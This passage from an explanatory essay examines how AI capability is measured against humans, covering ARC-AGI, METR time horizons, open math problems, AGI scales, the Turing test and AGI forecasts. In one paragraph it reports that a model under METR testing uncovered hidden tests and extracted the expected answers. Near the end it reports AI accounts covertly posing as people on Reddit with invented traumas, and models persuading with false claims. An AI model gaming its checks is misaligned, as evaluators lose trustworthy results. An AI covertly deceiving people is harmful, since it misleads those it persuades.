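so ten quite ordinary solvers would leave only about one puzzle in 600 without two solutions. Researchers found much the same with the first version of the test, ARC-AGI-1. According to *H-ARC* (2024), at least one of about ten people solved 98.8% of its public puzzles. *H-ARC* compares this "human best" score to the expert standard in chess and Go, but a chess champion has to win alone, whereas nobody in the group had to solve everything.

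The averages probably understate what people can do. Chollet and colleagues counted an attempt whenever someone looked at a puzzle for more than five seconds, so a participant who looked briefly and moved on counted as having failed it.

In May 2025, the best listed model solved 3% of ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54% that December, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77% in February 2026. Models passed all the human averages within about two months, but a model that missed a single puzzle was still below the group's 100%. Even if progress is steady, getting from the average to the group's score can take a long time. If a model's odds of solving a puzzle doubled every two months, it would go from 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) to 75% (3 to 1) in two months, but it would take about ten months to go from 60% to 98% (49 to 1), and it would never quite reach 100%.

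When AI reached human level on ARC-AGI-1 depends on which humans it is compared with. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored up to 88% in late 2024, which Chollet and colleagues describe as passing the "nominal human baseline". But the test's two original human testers had scored 97% and 98%, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports, and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched them only in February 2026, about fourteen months later. A company that claims human-level performance without saying which humans it means can choose between dates like these. The company definitions of AGI that Fletcher and Khan compared allow the same choice, because they could refer to the best person at each task, a random person or an average one.

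### Tests with a ceiling

People have solved every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, and a system far better than any of them could still score no more than 100%. Two such systems would get the same score even if one were much more capable than the other.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure that is supposed to have more room at the top. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. It measures the difficulty of the task, and a model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes. METR gives a model many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve of roughly this form to its successes and failures:

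P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time t. The horizon, h, is the task length at which that chance is one half, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 48-hour tasks.

To locate h, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic, completed some of METR's hardest tasks, and its estimated horizon of 12 hours came with a range from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could only say "at least 16 hours". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people that long. If a model completed all five, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere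 from 55% to 100%, because even a model with a 55% success rate would complete all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks.

Requiring a higher success rate keeps tasks useful for measuring models for longer, but only delays the point at which they become too easy. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's tasks were still hard enough to measure the length of tasks that models could complete 80% of the time.

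In November 2026 METR published results from a new set of tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the tasks would take people far longer than those in the old set, and others are more open-ended. The 16-hour limit therefore applies only to the old set, but it is difficult to establish how long people need for longer tasks. Even in the old set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Paying three professionals $150 an hour to each spend a 160-hour month on one task costs $72,000, and there is no human time to measure for a task that no person can complete.

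The choice of human affects METR's figures too. Its testers are professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they come to each task without the background that an employee would have. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, that moves the date at which models reach any given horizon by

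4 × log₂ 2.3 ≈ 4.8 months.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's trend is more reliable than its levels, unless METR gave harder tasks to better testers. ErnestScribbler could not check whether it did.

Even a reliable trend in human hours doesn't show how fast AI's ability is growing. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI has this problem. A degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale, but a point on a test has no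 such fixed value, so scores can show that one model is better than another but not by how much.

Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also differ in how hard they are for AI. OpenAI and Google have released data on how their models perform on employees' real tasks. Naam estimates from these data, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while extrapolating METR's earlier results gives several hours. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, but the gap is too large for that adjustment to explain. A claim that AI is "human-level at eight-hour tasks" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which tasks.

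### Grading work better than one's own

If people write a test's answer key, it will include their mistakes. Suppose the person who writes the key for a yes-or-no test is right 80% of the time. A model that answered every question correctly would score 80%, while a model that gave the same answers as the person, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

Comparing several people can help. Two people who are each right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, agree with each other on

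0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

of the questions. A perfect judge agrees with each of them on 80%, which would be a sign that it was better than either. But people often make the same mistakes. If the two always did, they would agree with each other every time and the perfect judge would look worse than both.

This is not yet a serious problem for the hardest judgments, because models are still worse than people at them. METR's new tasks included designing tests of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's own researchers found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had already used a collection of rated arguments when it tested Claude Opus 5.5. If a future model judged arguments better than the people who rated them, it could lose marks where it disagreed with them.

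People can recognise better work than their own when the result doesn't depend on their opinion. A chess player who could never have found a winning move can still see the checkmate, and a drug trial can show that a treatment works even if nobody understands why. In mathematics, the programming language Lean lets a computer check every step of a proof. Mathematicians must still confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove, and decide whether it matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Writing a proof in Lean can also take a huge amount of work. When an OpenAI model settled a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

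A model can also learn to exploit an automatic check. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model found ways to reveal hidden tests and, in one task, extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. In such cases, a person still has to decide whether the model achieved the task's purpose.

### Ratings without a human standard

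Elo ratings avoid a fixed ceiling because they measure players only against one another. Before each game, the system calculates a player's expected score,

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating)/400)).

After a game, the player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, E is the score expected from the two players' ratings, and K sets how much one game counts. With K at 20, a player gains 10 points for beating an equal and only 1.8 for beating someone rated 400 points lower. Programs can play one another, so their ratings can keep rising long after people can no longer compete with them.

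Ratings based on game results still require opponents of similar strength. If a program wins every game, the results can't show whether it is 800 points ahead or 8,000. A single rating for each program also implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. But if A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70% and C beats A in 70%, all three get the same rating, which wrongly predicts that every matchup will be even.

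Most work, unlike a chess game, has no winner. Websites such as LMArena extend chess-style ratings to chatbots by showing visitors answers from two unnamed models and asking which is better. These ratings also have no upper limit, but they depend on visitors' ability to recognize the better answer, so they bring back the grading problem that chess avoids.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Researchers can also set problems that nobody has solved yet. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of problems posed by Erdős. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test built from 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose the 68 for their difficulty and interest. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, so nobody needs to know the answer in advance.

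Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Astra had nearly perfect marks on Tier 4 of Epoch's earlier mathematics test, so the new one gives far more room to measure improvement.

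Two successes out of 68 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. The result also depends on the budget. In further attempts, with more money and changes to the method, Astra solved five of the problems at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had known solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them in a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI had released that month. The fixed-budget score therefore shows what one model could do for $300 a problem, which is a good way to compare models but a poor estimate of what AI could do with more money.

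Solving an open problem doesn't prove superhuman ability either. Many problems have stayed open because few people tried them, and Bloom's selection makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Some may already have been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions in the literature that Bloom's website had not listed. No mathematician has attempted the 68 problems under the same limits as Astra, so there is no human score to compare with Astra's.

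The choice of problems also still depends on human judgment, because Lean can certify a proof even if the result is unimportant. For a related test, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that Epoch relies on mathematicians' opinions to sort problems by significance.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence that doesn't mention people. They start from an agent that acts in an environment, observes what happens and receives rewards. Its universal intelligence is

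Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, represented by its rule for choosing each action based on everything it has seen so far. μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, described by a program that returns observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) measures the environment's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment that a computer could in principle produce, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's overall score.

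Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose there were only two environments, with K equal to 3 and 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simple one and 0.2 in the complex one scores

0.9/8 + 0.2/32 ≈ 0.119,

while an agent that earns 0.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.094. The first counts as more intelligent because it does better where the weight is greater. This preference for simplicity is the kind of weighting principle that Chilson and Schwitzgebel think nobody has, but it gives almost no weight to anything as complicated as a hospital.

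No one can calculate Υ. The sum has infinitely many terms, and the weights depend on K, which can't always be calculated either. Suppose a program could work out K for any string of symbols. A programmer could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose K is over a million bits. If this second program were only 10,000 bits long, it would be a 10,000-bit description of a string whose shortest description is over a million bits. This is a contradiction, so no program can work out K for every string.

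Researchers can estimate Υ by testing an agent in a random sample of simple environments, as Legg and Joel Veness did in 2011. But K also depends on the programming language, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that, in a suitably chosen language, even a very unintelligent agent can score close to the maximum. The definition is less useful for measuring intelligence above human level than for showing that the idea can have a precise meaning, since human performance doesn't limit an agent's score.

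### Scales that keep people as the reference

*Levels of AGI*, published in 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates AI by how it compares with people who have the relevant skill.

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | As good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | At least as good as 90% of skilled adults |
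| 4. Virtuoso | At least as good as 99% of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues rate breadth separately, so they class a chess engine as superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only emerging. Their scheme specifies which humans AI is compared with more clearly than most definitions of AGI do. Fletcher and Khan object that it leaves open which tasks should count. The scheme also has no levels above the fifth, so a program slightly better than the world champion gets the same rating as one that would beat that program every time.

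Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a different scale in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their scale covers ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, including mathematics, reading and writing, memory and speed, and each counts for 10% of the score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and neither earned any points for storing new long-term memories.

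Each ability is worth at most 10 points, so superhuman mathematics cannot make up for missing memory. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in the tenth scores 90%, whether it is as good at mathematics as a graduate or better than every living mathematician. The scale therefore helps identify what a machine with an uneven profile still lacks, but by design it does not measure how far the machine exceeds human performance elsewhere. The equal weights are also a choice, and giving memory more weight would have lowered GPT-5's score.

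The computer scientist Andrew Ng prefers to test machines on work. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes the Turing-AGI Test, in which a judge designs several days of tasks for someone working at a computer with internet access and video calls. For example, the judge might train the worker as a call-centre operator, then have them take calls and respond to feedback. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

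Ng keeps the best feature of Turing's game, a judge who can set any task without warning, but doesn't require the machine to pass as human. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, he thinks developers tune their models to any fixed test, and he adds that companies claim to be near AGI by lowering the standard for it. But one job is a small sample. If a machine could do 90% of jobs and failed completely at the rest, it would pass a test on one random job nine times out of ten. The chance that it would pass on ten different jobs is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A convincing result would therefore need many judges, many jobs and skilled people doing the same work for comparison. Even then, it would show only that the machine was at least as good as those people.

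### The case for a human yardstick

Employers have to compare a machine with the person who would otherwise do the job, and general capability scores are a poor substitute for that comparison. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities.

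Cost matters as well as quality. METR's newer measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Below that budget, the AI is better value. METR tried the measure on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where improvements are measured by training time. It estimated that human work cost very roughly $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed, and found horizons from $0 to $3,300 for six models. An AI that was better value than a person at every budget would have no horizon, but training time would still measure its improvements.

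Many risks also depend on what people can do. A government that wants to know whether a model could help an amateur break into a power company's computers has to know what amateurs can do without the model and how few experts could break in themselves. METR's main question about Claude Opus 5.5 was whether it would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic, compared with a pace that people had largely set. No one could answer either question from a model's universal intelligence score, even if someone could calculate it.

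Human units are also easy to understand, though this makes them easy to misread. METR warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do anything a person can do in two hours. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Someone choosing a model for a particular job would learn more from trying it on that job than from its horizon.

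A unit based on a living creature can still be useful for machines that far surpass it. James Watt rated steam engines in horsepower so that buyers could tell how many horses an engine would replace, and engineers still use the unit for engines stronger than any horse. It works because forty horses can do about forty times the work of one. Human labour adds up in the same way for jobs that people can divide among themselves, such as sorting letters, but not for chess. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who chose their moves by vote, so his strength can't sensibly be measured as a number of ordinary players, and neither can that of the programs that have since surpassed him.

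## What passing as human has told forecasters

Passing as human could be useful to forecasters even if human performance is a poor unit for measuring machines. If machines tended to pass a few years before they outdid people at most other things, forecasters could estimate the later date from the earlier one, even if the judges were easy to fool. People have been predicting since 1950 when machines will pass, so there is a record to check.

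### Turing's own forecast

Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of correctly telling machine from human after five minutes of questioning. No program came close in 2000. The Daily Dot took the chatbot Eugene Goostman's 2014 result as proof that the prediction had come true, but the trial was too small to settle the question. Better evidence came in 2023, when players of Jannai and colleagues' online game recognised a language model only 60% of the time, though their chats lasted two minutes instead of five.

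Jones and Bergen's results, first released in March 2025, showed that Turing's forecast had come true in the three-party test, about 25 years later than he predicted. Their judges were right in 27% of games against GPT-4.5 with its persona and 64% without it, so the model beat Turing's figure even with the basic prompt.

Turing also guessed that the machine would need about 10⁹ bits of storage, or 125 megabytes. Many home computers had that much memory in 2000, so the hardware arrived on time. But Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, which also beat his figure, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up

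405 × 10⁹ × 16 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹² bits,

or about 6,500 times his estimate. A much smaller program might do as well, but nobody has found one.

Meta released that model in July 2024, eight months before anyone reported that it could pass. Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, was still reporting the pass as news in June 2026. The date of a pass depends on when researchers run the experiment and when people hear about it. A one-year error is trivial in a fifty-year forecast, but it matters when predicting what models will do next year.

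Turing made a second, less quoted forecast in the 1952 radio discussion. The mathematician Max Newman suggested it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Turing agreed and said "at least 100 years".

### The bet for 2029

Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor is closer to that harder test. In 2002 they staked $20,000, payable to a charity of the winner's choice, on whether a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates, the computer and three people, by text for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours per trial. A committee with one member from each side and a third from neither side picks the judges and the human candidates.

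At least two of the three judges must call the computer human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the human candidates.

A perfect imitation could fail this test. If judges couldn't tell the candidates apart, the computer would be as likely as anyone else to finish in the top two, so it would meet the ranking condition about half the time, or slightly more often because of ties. It would also need two judges to call it human. A session has at least three trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer must win. If it had an even chance in each trial, it would win at least one of three 87.5% of the time and all three 12.5% of the time.

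Kapor's main argument in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) was that people learn by experience and that most of what they learn is tacit, so nobody writes it down. A machine that had read whole libraries would therefore lack much of what an ordinary person knows about having a body and feelings, and a smart judge could expose it by asking about them.

Kurzweil based his date on hardware and brain science. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per second to get

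10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

for a human brain, and expected conventional chips to reach this before 2020. He expected brain scanning to supply the software, perhaps with scanners the size of blood cells travelling through the capillaries. Once a machine had basic language skills, it would educate itself by reading.

The hardware arrived earlier than Kurzweil forecast, with a Chinese supercomputer exceeding 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2013. The advances in brain science he expected did not happen, but machines learned to converse without them. They acquired language by reading, which Kurzweil had treated as a later stage. Kapor had predicted that learning this way would fail, but he was wrong about short chats. In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, judges who asked about human experiences were among the least accurate at telling humans from machines.

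If Kurzweil wins the bet, he will have been right about the date but largely wrong about the method. He expected that the first machine to pass would work on principles copied from the brain, which would have been a good reason to expect it to match people at everything else. If a language model is what passes, forecasters won't have that reason.

Nobody has won the bet yet. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found Eugene Goostman lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims, although he could have tried to claim victory that year. Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about the bet in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and as of October 2025 they gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance. On Manifold, a prediction market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025.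 The Manifold question depends on an announcement of the winner by the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet.

A commenter at *AGI When?*, another Manifold question, gives a reason for doubt unrelated to ability, arguing that no one will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the rules require. This seems too confident, since GPT-4.5 needed only a prompt to pose as a person for five minutes, but keeping up an invented life for two hours with each of three judges is much harder. The written rules would let Kapor claim a win because the machine was obviously cleverer than a person, though the same commenter recalls a suggestion that this would break the spirit of the bet.

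### Turing tests inside larger forecasts

Metaculus builds a Turing test into both of its best-known questions about AGI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks for the date of a single system that can do four things. According to an early version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, it must:

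- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver award;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

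*On the Loebner Silver Prize* argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only one in which someone actively tries to make the machine fail. That was a reasonable view in May 2023. GPT-4 had already scored 87.5% on a large set of Winograd-style sentences and 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics, above the 600 that was enough for the 75th percentile in 2016. But the early wording also requires that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which is a problem for any model trained on much of the web.

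The community's median date has moved a long way:

| Date of forecast | Median date for weakly general AI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | about 30 |
| Mid-2022 | October 2042 | about 20 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | 1.8 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 2.0 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | about 1 |

The first three dates are from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the one for July 2025 is from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The median moved nearly 17 years closer between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared but nobody had yet shown a machine passing a three-party test. After Jones and Bergen released their results in March 2025, the median for that July was 16 months later than it had been two years before. Six snapshots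 can't isolate the effect of one experiment, but they give no sign that the pass made forecasters expect AGI sooner, and forecasters seem to have learned more from using the models.

The harder question is about the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus criteria, requires a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which judges can also send pictures and audio and are told to unmask the machine. The system must also use robotic hands to assemble a model Ferrari, answer exam questions in many subjects and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try. The Manifold copy requires at least 75% in every exam subject and an average of 90%, but by February 2026 Metaculus had dropped the 75% minimum, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*.

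The median for this question was June 2033 in October 2025 and April 2033 in February 2026. By the second half of 2026, Metaculus showed November 2030, with the middle half of the forecast spanning March 2028 to October 2036.

If a system meets the other conditions first, the question stays open. A machine could write better software than any programmer and answer every exam question, and Metaculus would go on waiting for the Turing test. The reverse can happen too, with a machine that fools expert judges for two hours but can't build the Ferrari. (A credible statement by the developers that their system meets all the conditions would also settle the matter, as would a vote by a small committee.) The median is therefore a forecast of whichever condition comes last. If the four were independent and equally likely, each would need a chance of

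0.5^(1/4) ≈ 84%

by the date on which all four together had a 50% chance. In practice they probably depend on each other, so the figure would be lower, but forecasters should still expect any single condition before the question as a whole. They do. A separate question from Metaculus (2022) had a long, informed, adversarial Turing test falling in May 2029, four years before the median for general AI at the time.

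As of October 2025, 41 Metaculus forecasters expected AGI to arrive 1.33 years after a machine passed the silver Turing test. Counting from March 2025, that would have been the end of July 2026. People still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, so nobody can score the forecast without first choosing a definition of AGI. It is also doubtful that a five-minute test with students and online participants counts as silver.

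Forecasts of the step from weak AGI to superintelligence are even vaguer. The newest median is 28 months, but the middle half of the forecast runs from about 8 months to almost ten years. Someone who knew the exact date of weak AGI would still have to plan for superintelligence at almost any time in the following decade. Adding 28 months to September 2027, the median date for weak AGI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI system. The comparison is rough, because different people answer the two questions and medians don't add exactly. Still, superintelligence could conceivably arrive before a general AI system that can chat convincingly for two hours and assemble a toy car.

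### Forecasts that leave resemblance out

A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post by a group of forecasters, finds the adversarial Turing test an odd thing to forecast, because an AI that passed might have no economic effect, for example if it was too expensive or laws prevented its use. The commenter would rather see forecasts of economic growth. Several other forecasts don't use the Turing test, which avoids this problem.

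AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 about high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, so the definition does not single out impersonation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. When AI Impacts asked instead when all occupations would be fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the 69-year gap suggests that wording affects such surveys more than most news does.

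The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, a year after the pass. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines AGI as outdoing professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree it existed before 2100. If so, the experts' median date was 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by then. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a median of 2047. These dates are nearly twenty years later than Metaculus' date for general AI. Much of the gap is probably due to the definition, since Metaculus requires two hours of chat and a few tests, which is far less than the work of every profession. The panel may also be too cautious.

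Forecasters at the AI Futures Project pay most attention to an "automated coder", an AI that could take over all the programming at a company trying to build AGI. They chose this milestone because such an AI could speed up research on its successors. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague start from METR's time horizon and assume it doubles every four to four and a half months.

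AI companies now publish measures of the same process. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Also in September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

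Each company reported its own figures using its own definition, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. A share like this can also jump when many tasks move from just below the line for "leading" to just above it, so a 26-fold increase doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as capable. But if the figures are even roughly right, they are better warnings than a Turing test, because they track the feedback that an intelligence explosion needs and the companies can repeat the measurements every few months.

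### Superhuman results before and after the pass

The table lists results from before and after the pass, which happened more than a year ago. Each is a well-known claim of high ability in its field, though not all of them show machines beating the best people.

| Date | Field | Result | Time from the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov | 28 years before |
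| March 2016 | Go | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | 9 years before |
| March 2025 | Conversation | Judges pick GPT-4.5 over real people | |
| June 2025 | Security | XBOW, an AI system, tops the US ranking at HackerOne, a site that rewards people for finding software flaws | 3 months after |
| July 2025 | Mathematics | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 4 months after |
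| June 2026 | Persuasion | AI out-persuades debate champions | 15 months after |
| September 2026 | Security | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its safety rules | 18 months after |
| September 2026 | Mathematics | GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath | 18 months after |

The gold-medal score was 35 points out of 42, and some of the students scored higher. XBOW's ranking rewarded volume as well as skill. "Critical" is OpenAI's judgment of danger, not the result of a contest with people.

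A forecaster who waited for a machine to pass as human before expecting superhuman machines would have missed two of the most famous ones, in chess and Go. The many results since March 2025 are weak evidence that the pass was a useful marker, because they also followed almost every other event of early 2025. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, would have been a more informative marker for mathematics. Its training rewarded correct answers, so a forecaster could infer that the next abilities to improve would be those with answers a computer can check, which they could not have inferred from GPT-4.5's skill at playing an introverted teenager.

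Passing as human most plausibly predicted skill at persuasion, which also happens in conversation and depends on understanding the other person. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI changed people's minds more than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is a stronger result than beating volunteers at seeming human, because the opponents were experts.

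But AI's persuasive ability was visible a year before GPT-4.5 passed as human. In a trial that Francesco Salvi and colleagues released in March 2024, people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were about 82% higher than with a human debater, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 65%. A forecaster who wanted to know whether AI would become superhuman at persuasion could have extrapolated from this trial.

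Persuading people and passing as human also differ more than they seem to. In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded mostly by packing their messages with factual claims, some of them false, whereas GPT-4.5 passed as human partly by pretending not to know things. A model that answered every question about tax policy with a dozen statistics would be persuasive, but people would quickly recognize it as a machine.

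Passing as human does tell forecasters something about covert persuasion, in which the listener must not know that a machine is talking. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts post more than 1,000 comments on a Reddit debating forum while posing as people, in some cases with invented traumas. They reported in a draft that the comments changed minds several times as often as human ones did, and that nobody on the forum had voiced suspicion that AI wrote them. The researchers dropped plans to publish after an outcry over the lack of consent, so the figures have not been properly reviewed. Forecasters could have foreseen this kind of deception from a Turing test but not from a mathematics test, though it was already under way when Jones and Bergen released their results.

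Machines have gone from failing to passing only once, so forecasters can't tell from this history how much the gaps vary. The order could also have been different. If developers had spent the 2010s training models on chat logs and neglected games, a pass might have preceded superhuman Go. If they had never trained models on human text, superhuman mathematics might have come before a pass. The choice of results matters too, because a table of tasks that robots still do badly, such as folding laundry in a stranger's house, would make the months after March 2025 look much less eventful.
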